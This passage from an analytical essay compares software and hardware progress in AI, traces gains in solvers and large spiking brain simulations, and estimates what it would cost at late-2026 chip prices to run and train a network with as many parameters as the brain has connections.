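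Cunningham and colleagues assume from these figures that research effort tripled each year, about as fast as algorithmic efficiency improved. Progress in chips has also required more and more research. Software may therefore have improved faster because research effort on it grew faster, even if its problems were no easier. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, since research effort and algorithmic efficiency could both have risen for other reasons.

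The size of software's lead also depends on whether gains from lower-precision numbers count as hardware or software progress. Running a network with 4-bit numbers requires both a chip with 4-bit circuits and software that keeps the network accurate. From the P100 to the B300, performance per dollar rose 1.39 times a year with 16-bit numbers on both chips, but 1.70 times a year if the B300 uses 4-bit numbers. The higher rate exceeds the lowest estimates of algorithmic progress. Attributing 1.70 times a year of the fall in open-weight model prices to hardware, instead of 1.43, would reduce the software gain from about 3.2 to 2.7 times a year.

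Measuring hardware only by arithmetic speed can also overstate software progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. Researchers who measured hardware in FLOP/s would mistake the remaining factor of 1.8 for better software.

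Finally, AI developers can use distillation to catch up with a leader, but a chip company cannot copy a rival's speed as cheaply. Estimates based on old benchmark scores or on the price of a fixed score include this advantage. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. *The Price of Progress* suggests distillation as one possible reason. The estimates of 1.6 to 6 times a year are therefore a fairer comparison with chips than the estimates of 16 to 60 times a year for catching up.

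### Solvers and textbook algorithms

In older fields, software has often improved about as fast as hardware, but rarely much faster. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply several shops from several warehouses. Integer programming also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Companies have for decades used programs called solvers to handle both kinds of problem.

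*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports an experiment that separated hardware gains from software gains by running new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new computers. Hardware had become about 20 times faster, while better algorithms had made solvers about 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on integer ones. Software had therefore improved more than hardware for integer problems but less for linear ones, although both kinds of solver benefited from the same short development cycle.

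Other researchers did a similar test with solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on modern hardware. They found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

In 2013, Grace reviewed progress in chess, Go, physics simulations, integer programming and logical formulas. She found that overall, gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, a figure Hernandez and Brown quote in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). She thought even this was optimistic, because problems that are improving quickly get more attention and are more likely to have good measurements.

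Sherry and Thompson (2021) looked at a much broader set of problems, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) reports that algorithms had improved dramatically for 14% of the 113 problems they studied. Algorithms for 30 to 43% of the problems had improved at least as fast as Moore's law, but those for about half had improved little. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) puts the median rate of improvement at 15% a year for inputs of a million items.

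A better algorithm often saves more on larger inputs because its work grows more slowly with input size. Sorting a list by comparing every pair of items takes about n² steps, while better methods take about n × log₂ n. The better methods need about 100 times fewer steps for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in a similar way.

For about half of Sherry and Thompson's problems, the best algorithm's work already grows as slowly with problem size as an exact answer allows. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* finds that algorithms for approximate answers can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger. Neural networks also produce approximate answers, which may help explain why they have improved more than the algorithms for most textbook problems.

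Algorithms have improved less in memory use than in speed. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* reports that for nearly 80% of the problem families it covers, the best algorithm's memory use grows as fast with input size as the original algorithm's. If neural networks follow this pattern, better algorithms will reduce a brain-scale network's memory needs less than its arithmetic.

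### Whether the lead can last

Cunningham and colleagues use a model of economic growth in which progress depends on research effort. If progress is steady, then:

growth rate of efficiency = return to research × growth rate of research effort

Software efficiency and the effort put into improving it have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimated return on effort is 1, meaning that doubling effort doubles efficiency. On that estimate, software progress would slow if effort grew more slowly.

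If research budgets stopped growing, staff numbers would stay the same, and computing power for experiments would grow only because chips improved, by a factor of about 1.45 a year. If salaries make up a third of research costs, in line with one estimate in the paper, total research effort would grow by a factor of 1.45^(2/3), or 1.28, a year. Algorithms would eventually improve at that same rate, more slowly than chips.

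AI systems could make up the difference by doing more of the research. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can then find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would speed up without any growth in other inputs if:

return to research × extra effort per point of ability × points of ability per unit of efficiency > 1

Ability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). With a return of 1, the condition holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%. At that threshold, a one-point gain leads to just enough new research to produce another point.

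The observed productivity gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answers are probably too high. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers roughly ten times as productive.

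Even a feedback loop below the threshold would speed up software progress. At 9% per point, each 1% gain in efficiency would lead to slightly less than 0.6% more, which would lead to a smaller gain in turn, for a total of about 2.4%. In the example with fixed budgets, this would raise algorithmic progress from 1.28x to about 1.8x a year, even if training runs did not grow. Software would stay ahead only if the reported productivity gain is real and applies to research as a whole.

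The threshold also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency has improved tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. If it has improved 1.6 times a year, the threshold rises to about 36%. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

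AI systems are getting better at making research decisions. When Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But companies' own tests may not show how much a model contributes to a whole research project. METR had six AI models try to improve a well-optimised version of the speedrun program, and they made only small gains, according to The Decoder. In October 2026, Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research.

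*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. Agents may quickly find the easy improvements and leave the hard ones.

Progress can also stall if AI improves only part of the work. Suppose a training run spends half of its computation on each of two tasks. Making one task ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, which makes the whole run only about 1.8 times as efficient. Removing that task entirely would only double the run's efficiency.

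The computing power needed for experiments may also limit software progress. If AI researchers have thousands of ideas but too few chips to test them, adding more researchers will not help much. Cunningham and colleagues note that a study that tried to measure how well extra researchers can replace computing power was inconclusive.

The best new methods might only work well in ever larger training runs, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests. In an extreme version of a model that assumes this, better algorithms stop making AI systems more capable once training runs stop growing, however many new ideas those systems produce. But researchers may have found such methods because they expected their training runs to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work in training runs of a fixed size.

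## Software and hardware gains in simulating biological neurons

Neuroscientists also run very large networks, and their programs have benefited from both faster chips and better software. These programs simulate living neurons and their electrical pulses, unlike the networks Cannell had in mind. The largest simulate roughly as many neurons as a human brain has, but they run slowly and do not learn or think as a brain does.

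### How a spiking simulation works

Most large simulations treat each neuron as a single point with a voltage. The voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and spikes from other neurons push it up or down. In each time step, the program calculates:

new voltage = rest + (old voltage − rest) × e^(−step ÷ time constant) + input from spikes

Suppose the resting level is −65 millivolts, the time constant is 10 milliseconds and each step lasts 0.1 milliseconds. If a neuron is at −55 millivolts, the leak removes 1% of the 10-millivolt difference from rest in one step, which takes the voltage to −55.1. Each arriving spike then changes it by a fraction of a millivolt. If the voltage reaches a threshold, such as −50, the neuron fires and the program resets the voltage.

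When a simulated neuron fires, the program looks up its outgoing connections and adds each connection's weight to the input of the receiving neuron, after a delay that represents the spike's travel time. The program repeats this process in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so one second of biological time takes 10,000 steps.

Delivering spikes usually takes more work than updating voltages. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) uses a test network in which each neuron has 11,250 incoming connections and fires about eight times a second. Each neuron therefore receives about 90,000 spikes per biological second, nine times the number of voltage updates.

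### Why connections fill the memory

The memory a simulation needs depends mainly on its connections:

memory = bytes per synapse × number of synapses

*Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* (Knight and Nowotny, 2020) reports that each synapse typically takes at least 32 bits, or 4 bytes, of memory. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the low estimate for the human brain, that comes to 400 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 5,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Even at 100 bytes each, the brain's 86 billion neurons would need only 8.6 terabytes.

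Four bytes is a minimum, because a simulator may also have to store where each connection leads and how long a spike takes to get there. Golosio and colleagues put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU, which leaves about 25 bytes per synapse to hold everything, including the simulation's other data. At 25 bytes each, 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2,500 terabytes, or about 31,000 80-gigabyte GPUs.

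An ordinary artificial network can store a connection in 2 bytes or less because it keeps its weights in full matrices, where a weight's position shows which two neurons it connects. A full matrix for 86 billion neurons would have more than 7 × 10²¹ entries, nearly all of them zero, so brain simulators have to list the connections that exist.

### Recomputing connections instead of storing them

Many brain models give a rule for connecting neurons, such as the chance that a neuron in one layer connects to a neuron in another, instead of listing each connection. The simulation program then draws the connections at random. Its random numbers come from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number. The program can therefore discard the connections and generate the same list of targets and weights again whenever a neuron fires, a method called procedural connectivity.

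Knight and Nowotny explain that spiking simulations leave much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle while it waits for data from memory. Recomputing the connections suits GPUs because it uses some of that idle capacity.

Researchers tested the method on a model of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. At 4 bytes each, the synapses would take up 97 gigabytes. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo 'Almost-Unlimited Size' Brain Simulations Using GPUs* reports that the researchers ran the model on a single TITAN RTX, a desktop card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

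*Supercomputer in your bedroom* (Vowles, 2021) reports that a GPU took 7.7 minutes to simulate each biological second in the model's ground state and 8.4 minutes in its resting state. In 2018, one rack of an IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer needed about 12 minutes, so the GPU took up to 35% less time. It also used about a tenth of the energy.

The idea was about 15 years old. Vowles credits Eugene Izhikevich with a similar method in 2006, while Bio-IT World's *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers* (2021) dates it to 2005. Izhikevich reported a simulation with 100 billion neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. His method had removed the memory limit, but speed was still a problem because simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days.

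Vowles puts the GPU's computing power at about 2,000 times what was available 15 years earlier. With 2,000 times less power, what took 7.7 minutes would have taken nearly 11 days, too slow to be useful. Without procedural connectivity, which was an old idea, the card could have held only about a quarter of the model's synapses.

The factor of 2,000 probably overstates how much GPUs improved. If their ordinary 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, it rose only about 90-fold in 15 years, so the larger figure presumably comes from comparing a GPU with the ordinary processors of 2006. Moving the simulation to GPUs also took new software. Knight and Nowotny used GeNN, a program that turns a description of a brain model into GPU code. Yavuz, Turner and Nowotny (2016) reported in *GeNN* that this code ran one network of a million neurons up to 200 times as fast as a single core of an ordinary processor.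 That comparison favours the GPU, since most processors have several cores.

The GPU beat the supercomputer despite having a much lower peak arithmetic speed. The Blue Gene/Q rack had a peak of about 210 trillion FLOP/s, 13 times the GPU's 16 trillion. But its 1,024 nodes had to keep sending each other spikes, while Knight and Nowotny's simulation ran entirely on one chip.

Procedural connectivity can only regenerate connections that a formula produced. A program would have to store the wiring of a real brain, which follows no known formula, and any weights that change through learning. The method therefore can't shrink a trained network like the one Cannell wanted to build.

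### Larger runs on supercomputers

Simulations that store their connections need much larger machines. NEST, a widely used simulator, ran networks with 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses on Japan's K computer, according to *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* (2012). In 2013 its developers reached 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on the same machine. Simulating one second of biological time took 40 minutes.

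NEST's memory layout kept its simulated networks from growing much larger. Each processor kept a record for every neuron in the network, even those with no connection to the neurons it was simulating. At one bit per neuron, each processor's copy takes 125 megabytes for a billion neurons and almost 11 gigabytes for 86 billion.

In *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018) changed how a simulated network's connections are stored across processors. Each processor stores only the connections that reach its own neurons, and keeps a list of which other processors need the spikes those neurons send. Memory use per processor therefore no longer has to grow with the whole network. For a network of 520 million neurons on the German supercomputer JUQUEEN, the researchers calculated that simulating one second of biological time would take 5.2 minutes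 instead of 28.5, a speedup of about 5.5 times from software alone.

Japanese researchers used a simulator called MONET, which divides sheets of brain tissue into tiles and gives each tile to one computer, so most spikes travel only to nearby tiles. In 2020 they reported a human-scale model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which ran 578 times slower than real time on the K computer. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with only about four inputs each, so the number of neurons makes this model look larger than it is.

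A later simulation on Fugaku, the K computer's successor, added the cortex and thalamus. RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) calls it the first human-scale simulation and reports 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses. That is about half the human brain's neurons and a third of the low estimate for its synapses.

The table lists some of the main runs. A slowdown of 100 means that one second of brain activity takes 100 seconds to simulate.

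| Model | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 2013 | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2018 | Blue Gene/Q rack | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | about 720 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | K computer | 68 billion | – | 578 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2021 | one GPU | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 462 to 504 |
| Human-scale cortex, thalamus and cerebellum, 2022 | Fugaku | 45 billion | 35 trillion | – |
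| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 32 GPUs | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | about 15 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 |

The macaque model allows the best comparison because its size stayed the same. In seven years it went from running about 720 times slower than real time to 15 times slower. Most of the improvement came from using 32 GPUs instead of one, which made the model run about 34 times as fast in the resting state as Knight and Nowotny's single-GPU version. The 32 GPUs were also of a different type from theirs, and together had enough memory to store the connections instead of recomputing them.

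The mouse cortex simulation has far fewer neurons than the human-scale runs but models each one in much more detail. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron consists of hundreds of connected compartments, and that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. However, the *Publication* page for Neulite, the simulator used, describes the neurons as "perisomatic" models. In such models, only the area around the cell body can produce spikes, so they leave out the dendritic spikes on which Dettmers based his high estimate of the brain's computation.

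This detail takes enormous computing power. Fugaku can do 442 quadrillion operations per second, so in 32 seconds it could have done about 1.6 trillion operations for each neuron. Carlsmith allowed at most a million operations per second to determine whether a neuron fires. Fugaku probably used only a small part of its capacity, but even 1% would be 16,000 times his allowance. This fits Cannell's objection that imitating a device in detail can take far more computation than doing its job.

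### Plans for JUPITER

A simulation with as many neurons as the human cortex may soon be possible on JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 GPUs. Futurism reported in January 2026 that a team led by Markus Diesmann planned to use JUPITER to combine models of smaller brain regions. According to the article, the team had already shown that a network on the supercomputer could effectively match the cortex's neuron count of 20 billion.

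The largest network that Golosio and colleagues ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. They projected that a larger supercomputer, JUPITER, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

To study larger machines, the researchers had four GPUs build their share of a much bigger network, as if thousands of other GPUs were building the rest. This tests whether the network fits in memory and how long it takes to set up, but not how fast it runs, because the four GPUs never exchange spikes with the missing ones. In some settings, real runs used more memory than these trials predicted.

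By this method, all of Leonardo could hold 3.5 × 10¹³ synapses, which Golosio and colleagues estimate is about 10% of the number in the human cortex. The planned JUPITER network would have about as many neurons as the cortex but, by the same estimate, less than a third of its synapses.

The main advance was faster network setup. When a connection crosses from one GPU to another, both need a record of it. They generate the same random connections from the same starting number, so they don't need to exchange lists. For the macaque model, this and other changes cut the setup time from 686 seconds to 56. The running speed hardly changed, with the slowdown factor falling from 16 to 15.

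### Whether communication sets a limit

In 2019 the computer scientist János Végh argued that brain simulations would stop benefiting from larger machines. He started from Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a job gets when P processors share it:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ P)

Here s is the share of the work that can't be divided among processors. If s is 0.1%, then 1,024 processors make the job about 506 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 1,000 times as fast. In a brain simulation, all the processors must regularly stop to exchange spikes and wait for the slowest one. Végh argued that these pauses would take up a growing share of the run time as machines grew, until extra processors were useless.

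Later results don't support a general limit on size. Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, but neuroscientists usually use larger machines to simulate larger networks. RIKEN reports that MONET's running time stayed nearly constant as the network and the number of computers grew together by orders of magnitude. *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) finds that most modern simulators scale linearly over a large range.

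His argument is stronger when applied to speed. To keep up with a real brain, a simulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds must update its neurons and deliver their spikes within that time. The macaque model on 32 GPUs takes about 1.5 milliseconds per step. Golosio and colleagues identify communication between computers as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons.

But programs don't have to exchange spikes at every step. If signals between neurons on different processors would take at least a millisecond in the brain, the program can wait up to ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds before sending a spike. Smaller models have already run faster than real time. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* (Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues, 2022) describes one, a model of a small patch of cortex on a specialised IBM machine. No human-scale model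 has come close to real time, so it is still unclear how much communication will limit its speed.

Speed would matter greatly if these networks had to learn from experience. Cannell imagined testing each candidate design for ten years of simulated life. Each test would take 150 years in a simulation running 15 times slower than real time, and 5,780 years at the cerebellum model's speed, which is 578 times slower than real time.

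### What the models leave out

A simulation can have as many neurons as a brain without behaving like a brain. The largest NEST networks connect their neurons at random. The mouse model draws on real data about cell types and the connections between regions, but not on a complete map of any mouse's cortex. It can't rewire itself, and Arkhipov told GeekWire that it lacks detailed sensory input and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

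Researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for much smaller nervous systems, such as those of the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm diagram to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammal neurons are larger and more complicated, so the cost with current methods would probably be higher.

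A wiring diagram also doesn't show how strong each synapse is. Researchers trace connections with electron microscopes, which reveal little about the molecules that determine synaptic strength. They could try to infer the strengths from recordings of activity in the same brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues find that such matched data are extremely rare. No method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

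Neural recording is improving more slowly than computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons has grown about 100-fold since 2008, which averages about 31% a year. Epoch AI puts the growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 49% a year.

It is also hard to tell whether a simulation is right. RIKEN reports that its human-scale model reproduced brain waves seen at rest, but networks with very different wiring could produce similar waves. Zanichelli and colleagues want stricter tests, such as whether a model controls a body properly and responds like a real brain when researchers disturb it. Some worm models already reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain fruit fly models reproduce the known activity of some circuits, but the field has no standard tests for larger brains.

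Artificial networks avoid most of these problems. Training sets their weights, so nobody has to measure them in a brain, and developers can test directly what the finished network can do.

A lack of data may limit brain simulations more than a lack of computing power. Arkhipov says Fugaku could already hold a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons. But RIKEN cites a forecast, based on trends in both supercomputers and brain measurement, that whole-brain simulations of non-human primates will become feasible only by 2040.

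## What a brain-scale network would cost one organisation

At late-2026 prices, an organisation could rent enough chips to run a network with 10¹⁴ parameters, the low estimate of the number of connections in the brain, for about $11 million a year. Training such a network would cost between about $270 million and $2.7 trillion, depending on how many parameters it uses for each token and how much text it learns from.

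### The price of a GPU-hour

NVIDIA's B300, which companies began buying in 2025, has 288 gigabytes of memory and a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it does 3.24 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the cost of a training run is:

cost = operations needed ÷ (3.24 × 10¹⁸) × price of a GPU-hour

Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, up from $4.55 a year earlier. The $7.19 figure comes from an index kept by Liquid Compute, a start-up that tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, and appears in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The price was $7.72 at the end of October, then fell when new American export rules left Asian data centres with chips they had planned to rent to Chinese customers.

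Rents for the older H100 have also gone up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price in one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October, customers were paying $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that NVIDIA told investors some customers had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate to renew long rentals of H100-generation chips.

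Rental prices have risen most for the newest chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, partly because the mix of chips on offer can change from month to month. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

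For training with 16-bit numbers, the newer B300 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 but costs 2.6 times as much to rent. A job of 10²⁴ operations therefore costs about $2.2 million on rented B300s and $1.9 million on rented H100s. The B300 is the better choice for a network that needs a lot of memory or can use 4-bit numbers.

Owning the chips is much cheaper if they are kept in use. The GB300 is the version of the B300 that NVIDIA sells in large racks. IntuitionLabs quotes an estimate that a rack of 72 costs about $5 million to buy, $5.7 million to deploy, and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run. If the chips are in use 80 to 90% of the time, that comes to $2.60 to $2.90 per GPU-hour, which is consistent with a working life of about five years. At $2.75 an hour, 10²⁴ operations cost about $850,000.

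This estimate is rough. IntuitionLabs took it from another website and also quotes a price of $3 million to $4 million for the same rack. Prices for smaller machines vary too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts a B300 "rack" at about $600,000 outside China, which suggests a server with eight chips. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives $770,000 to $1.2 million for an eight-chip server in the United States. These servers therefore cost $75,000 to $150,000 per chip, compared with $79,000 per chip in a deployed rack.

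Much of the purchase price is gross profit for NVIDIA. The company's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer, so its products cost about a quarter of their selling price to make.

### Running the network

At 4 bits each, 10¹⁴ parameters take up 50 terabytes. That fills the memory of about 175 B300s, which together cost $1,258 an hour to rent, or $11 million a year. If the brain has 10¹⁵ connections, a network of that size needs ten times as much memory, and the rent rises to about $110 million a year.

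The arithmetic takes far fewer chips than storing the connections. Updating every connection ten times a second needs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, slightly less than the 16-bit peak of a single B300, so memory determines the cost of a single copy. The chips also have enough bandwidth for ten updates a second, because each one can read its whole memory about 28 times a second.

Once an organisation has paid for the memory, it can run many copies that share the same weights. At 40% utilisation, 175 chips can do enough arithmetic to run 79 copies at ten updates a second, which brings the rent down to about $16 an hour for each copy. Each copy also needs its own working memory. Three racks with 72 chips each would hold 62 terabytes, leaving 12 terabytes for this. The racks would cost about $17 million to deploy, by the estimate IntuitionLabs quotes, or $13.6 million a year to rent.

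In the 2015 discussion, a reader took Cannell's figure of $1,000 per GPU-year, or about 11 cents an hour, and calculated that matching one person with 1,000 GPUs would cost about $110 an hour. The reader thought this could already compete with some human labour. At $16 an hour, it would compete with much more, but only if the network could do the work.

Making the network sparse does not reduce the rent for a single copy. Each token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. If only 1% of the parameters are active, the arithmetic falls to 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, but the memory stays at 50 terabytes.

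Sharing weights within the network reduces the memory it needs but not the arithmetic. If the whole network reused its weights as much as image networks do, the weights would fit in 100 gigabytes at 4 bits, which one B300 could hold. The network would still need 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would take three B300s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak and cost about $22 an hour in total.

### Training the network

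Training costs vary much more than running costs, because the number of training operations depends on both the active parameters and the number of tokens. The table applies the training rule to four versions of a network with 10¹⁴ parameters. For comparison, the first row shows a billion seconds of brain activity at Carlsmith's central rate. All prices assume 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

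| Training job | FLOP | H100s at $2.74 an hour | B300s at $7.19 an hour | Owned B300s at $2.75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime of brain operations | 10²⁴ | $1.9 million | $2.2 million | $0.85 million |
| Sparse, 1% active, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $230 million | $270 million | $100 million |
| Sparse, 5% active, as much text as Llama 3 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | $900 million | $1.0 billion | $400 million |
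| Dense, as much text as Llama 3 | 9.4 × 10²⁷ | $18 billion | $21 billion | $8 billion |
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | $2.3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $1.0 trillion |

The most expensive version costs 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, even though both have the same number of parameters. Making every parameter active raises the cost by a factor of 100, and increasing the text from 20 trillion to 2,000 trillion tokens raises it by another factor of 100.

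The cheapest version would probably be the least useful to an organisation, because each token passes through only a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens is very little text for training 100 trillion parameters.

Training also needs more memory than running the finished network. In a common setup, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, which hold the weight, a more precise master copy, the latest error signal, and two running averages that the optimiser uses. For 10¹⁴ parameters that is 1.6 petabytes, or the memory of about 5,600 B300s. The network would not fit on fewer chips, even if training ran for longer. The cheapest version needs 37 million GPU-hours, or about 8,500 chips for six months, which is enough chips to hold everything.

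Using 8-bit numbers might cut these prices by much less than half, because utilisation can be lower, as it was when DeepSeek trained V3. The largest job in the table would also have trouble reaching 40% utilisation, because it is well past the size at which Epoch AI expects efficiency to start falling.

### Electricity

Power adds little to the price of the smaller jobs but becomes a serious obstacle for the largest. The table assumes 1,100 watts for each B300, a six-month training run, and an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out cooling and other equipment.

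| Training job | Chips | Power | Cost of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime of brain operations | 70 | 78 kilowatts | $34,000 |
| Sparse, 1% active | 8,500 | 9 megawatts | $4 million |
| Sparse, 5% active | 33,000 | 36 megawatts | $16 million |
| Dense, as much text as Llama 3 | 660,000 | 730 megawatts | $320 million |
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 85 million | 93 gigawatts | $41 billion |

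At these prices electricity is about 1.5% of the rent. But 730 megawatts is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor, and 93 gigawatts would take about 90 such reactors. An organisation buying 85 million chips at $79,000 each would also need $6.7 trillion upfront, although a six-month run would use only about a tenth of the chips' working life.

The finished network is easier to power. The 175 chips draw about 190 kilowatts, nearly 10,000 times as much as a brain's 20 watts. If they run 79 copies, each copy uses about 2.4 kilowatts. Cannell later estimated about 1 kilowatt per copy for 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network.

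### When the largest job would cost $1 billion

If performance per dollar keeps growing at Epoch AI's recent average of 49% a year, the time until a job costs $1 billion is:

years = ln(cost today ÷ $1 billion) ÷ ln(1.49)

At this rate, the cost of training the dense network with 20 tokens per parameter would fall to $1 billion in about 20 years, starting from today's rent for a B300, or 17 years, starting from the owner's cost. If performance per dollar grows by 37.5% a year, the long-run rate for NVIDIA's best chips, it would take 25 years from today's rent. The cost of training the dense network on as much text as Llama 3 would fall to $1 billion in less than eight years at the faster rate.

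The projection for the larger job needs a 2,700-fold improvement, but energy use could stop progress well before that point. Electricity alone would cost $41 billion with today's chips. The sevenfold gain in energy efficiency that seems possible by 2037 would reduce this to about $6 billion. Getting it below $1 billion would require chips that use less than a fortieth as much energy per operation as today's. That is within the physical limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, but far beyond what the industry's roadmap implies.

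The smaller dense job doesn't have this problem, because its electricity already costs only $320 million. The main doubt for that job is whether prices will follow the trend. The rent for a B300 rose by 58% over the past year, so anyone renting that chip paid more for each operation, even though newer chips became available.

### What better algorithms would change

Better algorithms save money only if they allow a smaller network or less training text. An organisation that insists on 10¹⁴ active parameters and a fixed amount of text still has to pay for the same operations, so gains in algorithmic efficiency do not make any job in these tables cheaper.

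An organisation may want the abilities of the dense network with 20 tokens per parameter without needing a network that large. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year and chips improve by 49%, the cost of those abilities would fall about 4.2-fold a year, from $2.7 trillion to $1 billion in five and a half years. If algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year instead, the same fall would take about nine years.

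In five and a half years at the faster rate, algorithms would become nearly 300 times as efficient. If the reduction in compute were split evenly between parameters and tokens, each would shrink about 17-fold, and the network would have about 6 trillion parameters, too few to be brain-sized. An organisation interested only in the network's ability would therefore have little reason to train a brain-sized one.

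In the market for finished models, the price of computing has similarly diverged from the price of what it produces. Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Chip rents had risen over the past year. Better software, smaller models or lower profits for token sellers could explain the difference. Kress was speaking for a company that benefits when customers believe its chips are worth their rent.

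### Cannell's machine with current chips

In 2015 the reader who worked out the hourly cost also suggested that a company like Google could easily spend $100 million on 100,000 GPUs. Cannell agreed that the sum sounded about right, but said it assumed somebody had already paid for the research. By his formula, those GPUs could run 100 copies of a network with 10 trillion synapses, each updating 100 times a second, for a total of 10¹⁷ synapse updates per second.

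With 2 FLOP per update, the same work takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 222 B300s at 40% of their 16-bit peak. These chips would also have enough memory. The weights take up 20 terabytes at 16 bits each, which would fill the memory of 70 chips, so 222 chips would have 44 terabytes left for the copies' working data. At $79,000 per chip, the machine would cost about $18 million. If 4-bit arithmetic worked equally well, 36 chips would be enough. They would cost about $3 million, and the weights would fill half of their memory.

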